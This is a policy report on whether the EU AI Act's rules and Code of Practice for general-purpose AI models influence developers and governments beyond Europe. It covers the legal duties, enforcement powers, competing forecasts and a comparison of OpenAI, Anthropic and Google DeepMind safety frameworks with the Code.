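# The global influence of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

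## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and what a Brussels effect would be

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's main law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Much of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that sorts job applications, with the heaviest duties on systems in a "high-risk" class. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. The Act calls the company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market a "provider". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers.

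Many of the largest providers are American, and they sell the same models all over the world. The EU's rules might therefore change how developers behave elsewhere, or what other governments put into law. This kind of influence is usually called the Brussels effect. Looking for it requires knowing the rules in some detail, because an observer could recognise their influence in another country only where the requirements are fairly specific.

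### Two tiers of duty

Article 53 applies to every provider of a GPAI model. According to the law firm WSGR, a provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and summarise its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the copyright duty.

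Article 55 adds a second tier of obligations for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, and the open-source exemption does not apply to them. These providers must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and attack. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights, and be able to spread at scale.

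Nobody can tell in advance whether a model poses systemic risk, so the Act uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold this way, based on criteria such as tested capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

The threshold is a crude proxy. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) put the number of models above it at about 33, while the drafters of the accompanying code intended the stricter tier to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time. Some of the gap exists because one provider can have several models above the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation.

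### What the Code of Practice contains

The Act's duties are deliberately broad, and a company told to "mitigate systemic risks" does not yet know what steps to take. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) sets out those steps. Thirteen independent experts wrote its three chapters, with input from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

The Transparency chapter centres on a standard form that providers use to document their models. Under the Copyright chapter, signatories promise to collect only lawfully accessible data when they crawl the web, to respect machine-readable signals such as robots.txt (a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone), to limit infringing output and to handle complaints from rights holders. Prović points out that the copyright measures are the only part of the Code that follows specifically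 European law instead of an international consensus. If a foreign developer or legislature adopted these measures, it would therefore probably have taken them from the EU.

The third chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), Safety and Security, contains ten commitments. It is relevant only to providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's version of the frontier safety frameworks that several developers already had. It must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. The AI Office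 receives an unredacted copy.

The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The provider must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights or public health. For each risk, it gathers background information, runs state-of-the-art evaluations, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The provider keeps monitoring after release, and as part of this it normally gives outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

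The signatory then compares the results with its own tiers, allows a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess again. The signatory sets the tiers, but they must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model can do. The Code prescribes the procedure in great detail but leaves the level of acceptable risk largely for the signatory to justify, so a country or company that copied the Code would import the procedure but not a common safety standard.

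The safeguards come in two kinds. Safety mitigations, such as filtering training data or opening access in stages, must withstand people who try to get round them. Security mitigations protect the model from theft. Samwald and colleagues are unusually specific that these must at least withstand a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no inside access. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than some model anyone can already download.

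All of this goes into a Model Report, which the provider must submit to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The provider explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold, and attaches evaluation results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A provider acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one. It must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models. Signatories publish only summaries, and only as far as is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so outside researchers studying the Code's influence can see only a small part of the record.

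Signatories also commit to dividing responsibility for systemic risk within their organisation into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to assigning each to suitable people from the board downwards. This division is apparently not easy to apply, since the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret that one commitment.

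A company must report a serious incident within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved. It has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying itself out of its storage), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The duty applies even if the company only reasonably suspects a causal link between its model and the incident.

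### The Code's legal standing

Every provider covered by Articles 53 and 55 must fulfil the duties in them, but signing the Code is optional. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

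A company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity. Under EU product law, that presumption means a company that follows an official harmonised standard counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. The Code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could in principle find that a signatory that had followed the Code faithfully had still breached Article 55.

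Signing the Code has practical advantages. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that under its guidelines, the Commission places more trust in signatories, while other providers can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Article 56(6) of the original Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, allowed the Commission to strengthen a code's status by approving it and giving it "a general validity within the Union". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, replaced that paragraph and removed the power to grant general validity. Under the adopted text, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties, monitors how well it works and publishes its view of the code's adequacy.

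### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI duties begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over GPAI providers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for GPAI models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main high-risk duties begin for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment |
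| 2 August 2028 | Main high-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus set the last two dates. The listed high-risk uses were originally due to come under the rules in August 2026, and the European Union attributed the change to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The Omnibus did not change the GPAI dates, so reports that Europe has "delayed the AI Act" are true of the high-risk rules but not of the rules for GPAI models.

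The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as a model developer's own chatbot. The Office's powers over these systems, which include inspecting business premises in the EU, are in addition to its powers over models.

### Powers and fines

Christoph describes the powers over GPAI models in order of increasing severity. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts raises an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model, either itself or through appointed experts, with access that can extend to source code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, at most, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider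 can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission may make them binding and close the matter in return.

In the European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office called informal technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice". It keeps its formal powers for cases where those dialogues fail.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. A hypothetical provider with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. Because the limit is based on worldwide turnover, a provider with few European customers faces the same maximum as one of equal size that earns most of its money in Europe.

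A provider that refuses to hand over information or give access to a model faces the same 3% ceiling as one that infringes the Act's substantive duties, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 101*. For the invented provider, that means a fine of up to €900 million. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which would mean €300 million, but Article 101 contains no such cap. The lower figure seems to come from Article 99(5), where Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* places it, and which concerns misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies. Before any fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

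### Three kinds of influence

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to regulate global markets on its own, without a treaty or coercion. In Bradford's account, EU rules spread mainly through market forces, given conditions such as a large home market. Other writers use the term more broadly. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf distinguishes four things it can refer to: EU law that applies directly to foreign companies, imitation by foreign legislatures, voluntary adoption by companies, and the spread of EU standards through international agreements.

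The term "Brussels effect" is better reserved for influence beyond the Act's direct legal reach. Article 2(1)(a), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Suppose a developer in California tests a model as the Code prescribes and sends the AI Office a Model Report because it wants customers in Paris. Although the testing happens in California, the company is obeying the law of a place where it sells. Its conduct is evidence that the rules bind companies selling in the EU, but little evidence of whether the rules have spread beyond that market.

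A **de facto effect** occurs when companies apply EU rules in markets where no law requires it. The clearest evidence would be a developer also putting a model sold only in the United States through the Code's full procedure. Real cases will usually be less clear, because developers tend to sell one model everywhere, and an American user may benefit from a safeguard that exists only because of Article 55. It is reasonable to count this as a de facto effect if the company could have limited the safeguard to Europe but chose not to. The practice should also be new since the Code or its drafts, and no other law or earlier company plan should explain it.

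A **de jure effect** occurs when other governments model their rules on the EU's. The best evidence would be drafters saying that they did so, for example in a committee report. The next best would be shared details too specific to be a coincidence, such as the 10^25 threshold, the Code's four compulsory risks or its sequence of incident deadlines. A statute that accepted a Model Report written for the AI Office would also count, as would a national law implementing an international agreement that the EU's rules had demonstrably shaped.

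A general resemblance to the Code is weak evidence of EU influence in either case, because the Code itself drew on earlier work. Prović traces its main ideas to the G7's Hiroshima Process, the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit and developers' own frameworks, and describes it as "designed less to export new rules" than to give emerging norms legal weight. Prović works at the AI Office, so this is an insider's reading. A more ambitious statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu called the Safety and Security chapter a possible starting point for global standards. If Prović is right about the Code's sources, a foreign law that requires a safety framework and model evaluations may draw on those same sources rather than on the Code.

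The AI Act can influence other countries' laws without its rules for GPAI models doing so. If a country copied the EU's high-risk categories, for example, that would be a de jure effect of the Act, but it would not be evidence that the GPAI rules had any influence.

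## Theory and forecasts: should the rules spread?

Anu Bradford's 2020 book *The Brussels Effect* names five conditions under which EU rules spread through markets:

- **Market size:** the EU market is too valuable for companies to give up.
- **Regulatory capacity:** the EU has the expertise to write good rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- **Strict rules:** the EU demands more than other governments do.
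- **Targets that cannot move away:** a company cannot escape the rules by relocating.
- **Non-divisibility:** it costs a company more to keep different standards for different markets than to follow the EU's standard everywhere.

The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Many websites outside Europe now ask all visitors for consent to process personal data, because one procedure for everybody is simpler than two. Under the GPAI rules, the first four conditions mostly explain why a company would comply in Europe. Commentators disagree about the fifth, which largely determines whether the company would behave the same way elsewhere.

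### Would companies comply in Europe?

A developer pays to train a model before selling it, so each additional region is worth selling in, and the EU has about 450 million consumers. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) calls American companies the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU and warns that compliance costs and fines could deter them from investing in AI. Nagrath, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, intends this as criticism, but the warning makes sense only if these companies stay in Europe and bear the costs, as Bradford's theory predicts.

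Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The AI Office has strong powers on paper. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found evaluation bodies in eleven of the places it studied, and only the AI Office could act on an evaluation's findings. But it also cites Iradukunda's argument that the Office has too few resources for its mandate, so providers may end up leading the Code's implementation themselves. Prović likewise thinks the Code could matter beyond Brussels, but only if the Office builds up its capacity.

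CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Safety and Security chapter went far beyond what companies were doing when it came out. Hardly any had defined what level of risk they would accept, and one review that CSET cites found that fewer than half reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. This is compatible with Prović's view that the Code mostly collects existing commitments, since a company can make a commitment without carrying it out well. The EU's rules also cover more models than those of some other jurisdictions. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the figure that California and South Korea use, and Korea adds two further conditions. However, the Code sets strict procedures without being strict about how much risk is acceptable.

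The targets cannot easily move away. Bradford contrasts consumers with capital. A bank can book a trade in another financial centre, but a model developer cannot move its European customers to another continent. Moving its headquarters wouldn't help either, because the Act applies wherever the provider is based. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases publicly. A company can still withhold a model from Europe or release it there late.

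### What the 2022 forecasts assumed

Two well-known forecasts came out while the Act was still a proposal. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Centre for the Governance of AI, GovAI), Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expected both a de facto and a de jure effect for parts of the Act. They adapted Bradford's conditions. For example, where Bradford asks whether the target of regulation can leave, they ask how far demand for a product would fall if compliance made it more expensive or less useful.

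They thought a de facto effect was most likely among large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems, which they estimated made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Medical devices, some worker-management systems and certain legal technology were strong candidates. Credit scoring and many government applications were weaker candidates because those markets tend to be regional.

They described four routes to the de jure effect. Governments might copy EU rules they expected to be good. The EU might promote its approach in international bodies, or use trade rules to reward countries that copied it. Once companies were already following EU rules, a similar law at home would also burden them less. They considered China more likely than the United States to copy EU rules, because it had copied more EU laws before.

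Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, predicted a limited Brussels effect based on three sets of provisions. AI in regulated products such as medical devices would widely follow EU rules because running two production lines is expensive, though foreign companies and international standards bodies would help shape those rules. Chatbots on websites would tell users everywhere that they were talking to a machine, since that costs almost nothing. In services such as hiring and education, the Act's reach would depend on how the software was built. LinkedIn's algorithms, for example, draw on one worldwide network, so a change made for Europe would tend to affect everybody, but a company that builds a separate hiring model for each country could follow the Act in Europe alone.

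Neither forecast was about the GPAI rules, which did not exist yet. The proposal did not class "foundation models", an older term for roughly the same technology, as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung saw that lawmakers might add requirements for these models. They suggested that even without such requirements, developers might make the models EU-compliant so that products built on them would satisfy the Act by default. They also assumed that the EU had high regulatory capacity and that the United States was unlikely to legislate more strictly. The Brookings analysis covers no provision on general-purpose models.

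The forecasts' predictions about the high-risk rules have not had a proper test, because the main high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. The fact that few companies outside Europe follow those rules therefore doesn't refute either forecast. Neither forecast examined the duties that came first. Their reasoning still applies to those duties to some extent, because a frontier model that serves the whole world from one set of weights (the numbers that training produces) looks more like LinkedIn than like a hiring tool built for one country.

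Anderljung later became one of the vice-chairs who helped draft the Code. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), three chairs and six vice-chairs wrote the Safety and Security chapter. The GovAI forecast predates that work by more than two years, but it included the argument that designing EU rules well was globally important if they were going to spread.

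### Can companies divide their compliance?

Christoph's *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (2026) makes the main argument against a Brussels effect. As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild the infrastructure they used to store data, move it and record consent, and then had no economic reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI provider, by contrast, can offer the same trained model in every market and change the documents that accompany it. It can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. Producing a second set of documents costs little compared with building the model.

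Iradukunda takes the other side in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (2025), written for the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety from Africa. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the whole model, not to the products around it. Customising a model for each market is costly, so on this argument the Code becomes the global baseline for the companies that sign it. CSET similarly argues that training a model above the 10^25 threshold costs so much that providers are unlikely to develop separate versions just to avoid the Act in some places.

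The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models. Reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the models themselves, and EU requirements could then shape what developers do everywhere. But Christoph argues that the EU must specify those requirements early enough, which is the closing window in the paper's title. Without detailed guidance, companies build compliance systems around their own reading of the law, and these become specific to one jurisdiction and expensive to unify later.

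The question is which of the Code's measures change something that all markets share, and the cost of training doesn't settle it. Splitting a product into two versions early in its development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", is expensive. But a developer could also split a model late, by training it once and then making two versions with different safety training. That would cost much less than training two models from scratch, so CSET's argument is strongest for measures that affect the early stages of training.

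### An example with invented costs

Suppose a developer sells one model worldwide and has already decided to follow the Code in Europe. For each measure, it can either extend the practice to the rest of the world or keep a looser one there, and it picks whichever is cheaper. All the figures below are invented. They are in millions of euros per model and count only the costs beyond those of complying in Europe.

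| Measure | Cost of extending it everywhere | Cost of a looser practice elsewhere | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report and notifications | 3 | 0 | Europe only |
| Serious incident reports | 2 | 0 | Europe only |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 6 | 1 | Europe only |
| Protecting the weights from theft | 5 | 300 | Everywhere |
| Safety training | 4 | 15 | Everywhere |
| Tests before release | 10 | 12 | Everywhere |

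Reports are easy to divide by region, because the company can send them only to the AI Office. Filters that block dangerous requests are also fairly easy to divide, because the company can switch them off for customers in a given region. These filters are a safety measure, so the paperwork is not the only part that can be divided.

Weight security is the opposite case, because a thief who steals a copy from a data centre in Texas has the same model that Europeans use. The company would need a second model to protect the European one and spend less on security elsewhere, which is why the looser practice costs €300 million here.

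For the other two measures, the choice depends on whether a second version would cost more than the business lost by selling one version everywhere. Safety training might make the model refuse more requests and lose the company €4 million in business outside Europe. If making, testing and maintaining a second version would cost €15 million, the company would keep one version. If the refusals lost it €20 million in business instead, it would make two.

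Users outside Europe get a tested model if the company waits for the tests and launches everywhere on the same day. If each week of waiting costs €5 million in sales outside Europe and the tests take two weeks, waiting would cost €10 million, less than the €12 million cost of a separate European launch. If the tests took six weeks, waiting would cost €30 million, and the company would launch elsewhere first. The Code allows this because it ties the Model Report to the date a model reaches the EU market.

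Based on the figures in the table, following every measure everywhere would cost an extra €30 million, and the cheapest mixture would cost €20 million. The company would follow part of the Code worldwide and the rest only in Europe. In this example, Christoph is right about the reports, and Iradukunda is right about the weights and, for now, the training and the tests.

A developer might also have protected its weights without any EU rule, because they are valuable. Non-divisibility explains why a practice spreads once a company has adopted it, but not why the company adopted it.

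The division also means that people in other countries may get a safer model while the reports that would let their regulators check this stay in Brussels. As a partial remedy, Iradukunda suggests, according to Schwab and colleagues, that a country could keep its own database of serious incidents, organised by the Code's categories of harm, and share it with the AI Office, which can investigate. Iradukunda also warns that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements. Regulators elsewhere could also accept evaluations that a developer has already carried out for the EU. An article in Tech Policy Press calls the systemic-risk regime "the sharpest test" of whether compliance work can be reused in this way. If it can, developers could extend the reports to other countries at lower cost, which would weaken the case for the division.

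### Learning from the EU instead of following it

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the idea of a single standard spreading from Brussels with an alternative, experimentalist governance. In this theory, the Act is one approach to AI regulation among several, and governments try different rules, cooperate and leave open which will turn out best. The Code fits this theory quite well, given how much its drafters borrowed from elsewhere.

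In *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), the London think tank Chatham House expects the Code to have a global impact, but many of the paper's recommendations are experimentalist in spirit. It calls the Code a "playbook" for making decisions about AI democratically. It wants the AI Office to support a public report on how the drafting went, including how to keep an open consultation from becoming overcrowded and how to deal with lobbying. It then wants the Office to share the lessons with the international network of AI safety institutes and the OECD, whether or not other countries choose strict laws.

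The best reply to Crum is that regulators need evidence to learn from, and the Code keeps most of its evidence confidential. A regulator in Brazil or Japan can read the Code, but it can't see which Model Reports satisfied the AI Office, or why. The market mechanism can work without that openness, since a developer can apply the same security to its weights everywhere without any foreign official knowing. Crum's theory would gain support if the EU revised the Code because something had worked better abroad.

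Chatham House also points out that many companies signed despite their protests, and infers that they will mostly try to comply with rules made in Brussels. That inference seems fair for Europe but is weaker evidence of global impact, because a company that signs is choosing how to meet a legal duty in a market where it sells.

### Would it be good if the rules spread?

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, warn that the Act could reduce the global reach of EU policy even if other countries imitate the law. The Act follows the template of product-safety law, which sets technical requirements that a product must meet before it goes on sale. Countries that copy this template may adopt the requirements without the wider protection of fundamental rights that the EU also wants to promote.

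This objection fits the high-risk rules better than the GPAI rules, because a provider's duties under the Code continue after release. But it still applies in part to the GPAI rules, because fundamental rights are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. A country that copied only that list would get a security regime with little about discrimination or privacy. Copying the whole Code would avoid some of this, though signatories would still have a good deal of discretion.

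*Risk without borders*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that in a field changing as fast as AI, a regulation has to be good before it can serve as a model for others. Siegmann and Anderljung likewise expected governments to copy EU rules partly because they would consider the rules well made. Quality matters less for the de facto effect, because a company will apply even a mediocre rule in every market if following different practices in different markets costs more.

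### Politics and the later assessments

Bradford's five conditions concern the EU, companies and markets, and largely leave out pressure from a foreign government on the EU not to enforce its rules. Schwab and colleagues report that Anton Leicht's doubt centres on this pressure. Leicht argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed the Act's implementation and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. In Leicht's account, EU technology rules could reach across borders when few politicians were paying attention, but more are now. Leicht concludes that countries without frontier developers should focus on how people use AI models rather than try to govern how companies build them.

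The point about delay is weaker for GPAI than for the rest of the Act, because the Digital Omnibus did not change the GPAI dates. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had acknowledged American opposition to international rules and said that the EU would keep enforcing its own. This is the best available reply to Leicht, but it is a statement of intent. Only a formal decision against a large American developer, upheld under pressure, would show that Leicht was wrong about enforcement.

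CSET's optimism about the Code is now somewhat out of date. It saw the Code's voluntary status as the main limit on its global role, because a provider could devise its own way to comply. But it expected the Commission to formally adopt the Code, and it expected the Code to carry a presumption of conformity, which would give companies a strong incentive to sign. Neither has happened. CSET's more modest suggestion, that the Code shows non-signatories how much rigour regulators are likely to expect, still stands.

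Charles Mok of Stanford University is more sceptical. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than for earlier digital services. In the Network Law Review, Almada also sees theoretical and empirical reasons to expect limited influence, but holds that a definite answer must wait for more evidence. Both discuss the AI Act as a whole, so their doubts do not settle whether the GPAI rules will spread. Mok also wrote only a few months after the GPAI duties began, and well before the AI Office could enforce them.

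In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, praised the Code for placing detailed measures under broad commitments, such as keeping risks acceptable. A company that followed the letter of a measure but defeated its purpose would still break the broader commitment. Campos expected companies to change gradually, with significant effects by mid-2026. That date has passed, and developers' published frameworks and model documentation can be used to test the prediction.

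## Evidence from developers: safety frameworks, the Code and early enforcement

Developers were writing safety policies well before the Code existed, so a practice that matches the Code may predate it. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In such a framework, a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. OpenAI followed later that year with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, developers promised governments that they would publish such documents.

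According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven companies have followed Anthropic's example, and their frameworks became a foundation for AI regulation around the world. When Anthropic decided to sign the Code, it similarly wrote that the frameworks the Code requires build on its own policy. This agrees with Prović's account of the Code's sources.

### Practice before the Code

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the Code's third draft with what companies already said they did. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to the measures under the draft's 16 safety and security commitments. For most of the measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

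The comparison is most useful for identifying practices in companies' current documents that are not evidence of the final Code's effect, because the companies had already described them in early 2025. It can't show how the overlap arose. The drafters may have written down what companies were already doing, companies may have adjusted their policies as they watched the drafts develop, or both may have followed the Seoul commitments. The comparison also covers only companies' documents, not their conduct, and Stelling and colleagues make no claim about legal compliance. The final chapter has ten commitments instead of 16, so the match with the text that companies eventually signed may be looser.

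A passage can be relevant to a measure yet fall well short of it, which helps explain how CSET could find the Code far ahead of company practice in the same year. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also found that vague wording made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

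Companies scored lowest in three areas that the Code covers. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored near zero for committing to look for risks nobody had identified yet, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The Code requires measurable risk tiers, a search for risks beyond the four compulsory ones, and a clear assignment of responsibility for assurance. Progress in these areas would be better evidence of EU influence than more tests of whether models can help with biological weapons. Most frameworks already covered that danger, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

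### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also absent from the Commission's list.

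Meta did not sign the Code, but it is a poor control group for the signatories because Articles 53 and 55 bind it too. It has also published a safety framework, so publishing one doesn't depend on signing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company policies with the final Code, includes a version of Meta's framework dated 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out. The comparison includes no framework for the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, so there was no published policy to check for the Code's influence on them.

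### Three frameworks compared with the Code

| Developer | Policy that predates the Code | Main documents since | Stated link to the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (2023) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Serves as the public summary that the Code requires |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Frontier Compliance Framework (2025), rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Anthropic names the Code among the rules its compliance framework addresses |
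| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | Versions 3.0 (2025) and 3.1 (2026) | The Code is not among the influences it lists |

**OpenAI** keeps its own policy separate from its legal compliance. The Preparedness Framework describes how the company wants to manage severe risks, including where its approach exceeds legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, meets the requirements of both the Code and California's frontier AI law. Its four risk categories are the four that the Code makes compulsory.

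Most of this document applies to OpenAI's frontier models in all regions. Before deploying a model, OpenAI tests it against risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also records why it accepted the risk and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The Code requires this record, but OpenAI could have included it only in its European compliance documents.

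Other passages are specific to the EU. OpenAI promises to update its Model Reports when its reasons for accepting a risk have weakened, but only for models subject to the AI Act. The board of OpenAI Ireland, the legal provider of its models in the EU, oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the Code, it will write a plan to correct this. These passages concern reporting and corporate responsibility, while the tests and risk tiers are the same in all markets. This is roughly the split one would expect from the arguments about divisibility.

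The framework is weakest on harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and, unlike for the other categories, doesn't set out tiers of increasing capability. It doesn't yet estimate the probability and severity of this harm, and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A company can therefore adopt a risk category from the Code without having much of a procedure for handling that risk.

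**Anthropic** also added harmful manipulation to its framework, in circumstances that point more clearly to the EU. In December 2025, it presented its Frontier Compliance Framework as its response to California's SB 53. The risks listed were cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage or loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic described the framework as covering "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", and the list included harmful manipulation. The thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy do not cover manipulation.

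The Code requires developers to address manipulation as a risk, and Anthropic has confirmed that its compliance framework addresses the Code. The Code is therefore the most likely reason Anthropic added manipulation, although the company did not give one. Anthropic may also have been following an industry trend, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added sections on manipulation in 2025.

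The Responsible Scaling Policy shows little sign of EU influence. None of Anthropic's published notes on its revisions up to May 2026 mentions the Code. Anthropic adopted a six-month interval for its evaluations in October 2024, before the Code existed, so the resemblance between the Code's six-monthly updates and the reports Anthropic now publishes every three to six months on the risks of its models is weak evidence of EU influence.

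**Google DeepMind** barely acknowledges the EU in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets no regional limit on its assessments. The influences it lists include a British government paper, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic's announcement about compliance with California's law, but not the Code.

Some of the wording is nevertheless very close to the Code's. When Google DeepMind releases a new version of a model, it asks whether the change could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. The Code uses almost the same test to decide when a provider must update a Model Report, and OpenAI uses it in the passage that applies only to models under the AI Act. Google DeepMind also allocates responsibility for risk "across all levels of the organization", which closely follows the Code's commitment.

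Google's drafters very likely had the Code in mind. They could have put these provisions in a European annex but didn't, which is some of the better evidence for a de facto effect. But this evidence only concerns a written procedure, and outsiders can't tell whether Google has repeated any assessment that it would otherwise have skipped.

The Code has also become a drafting aid for other companies. METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework that anyone may copy. It draws mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and secondarily on existing company policies and California's law. METR does not recommend the framework for companies without regulatory requirements to meet, so its purpose is to help with compliance, not to promote the Code as best practice.

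### OpenAI's account and the question of European versions

OpenAI described its alignment with the Code in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began. The company stresses continuity, noting that for years it has tested models before release, published system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) and brought in outside testers. It says the Frontier Governance Framework builds on the Preparedness Framework and explains how existing practices fit the new legal requirements.

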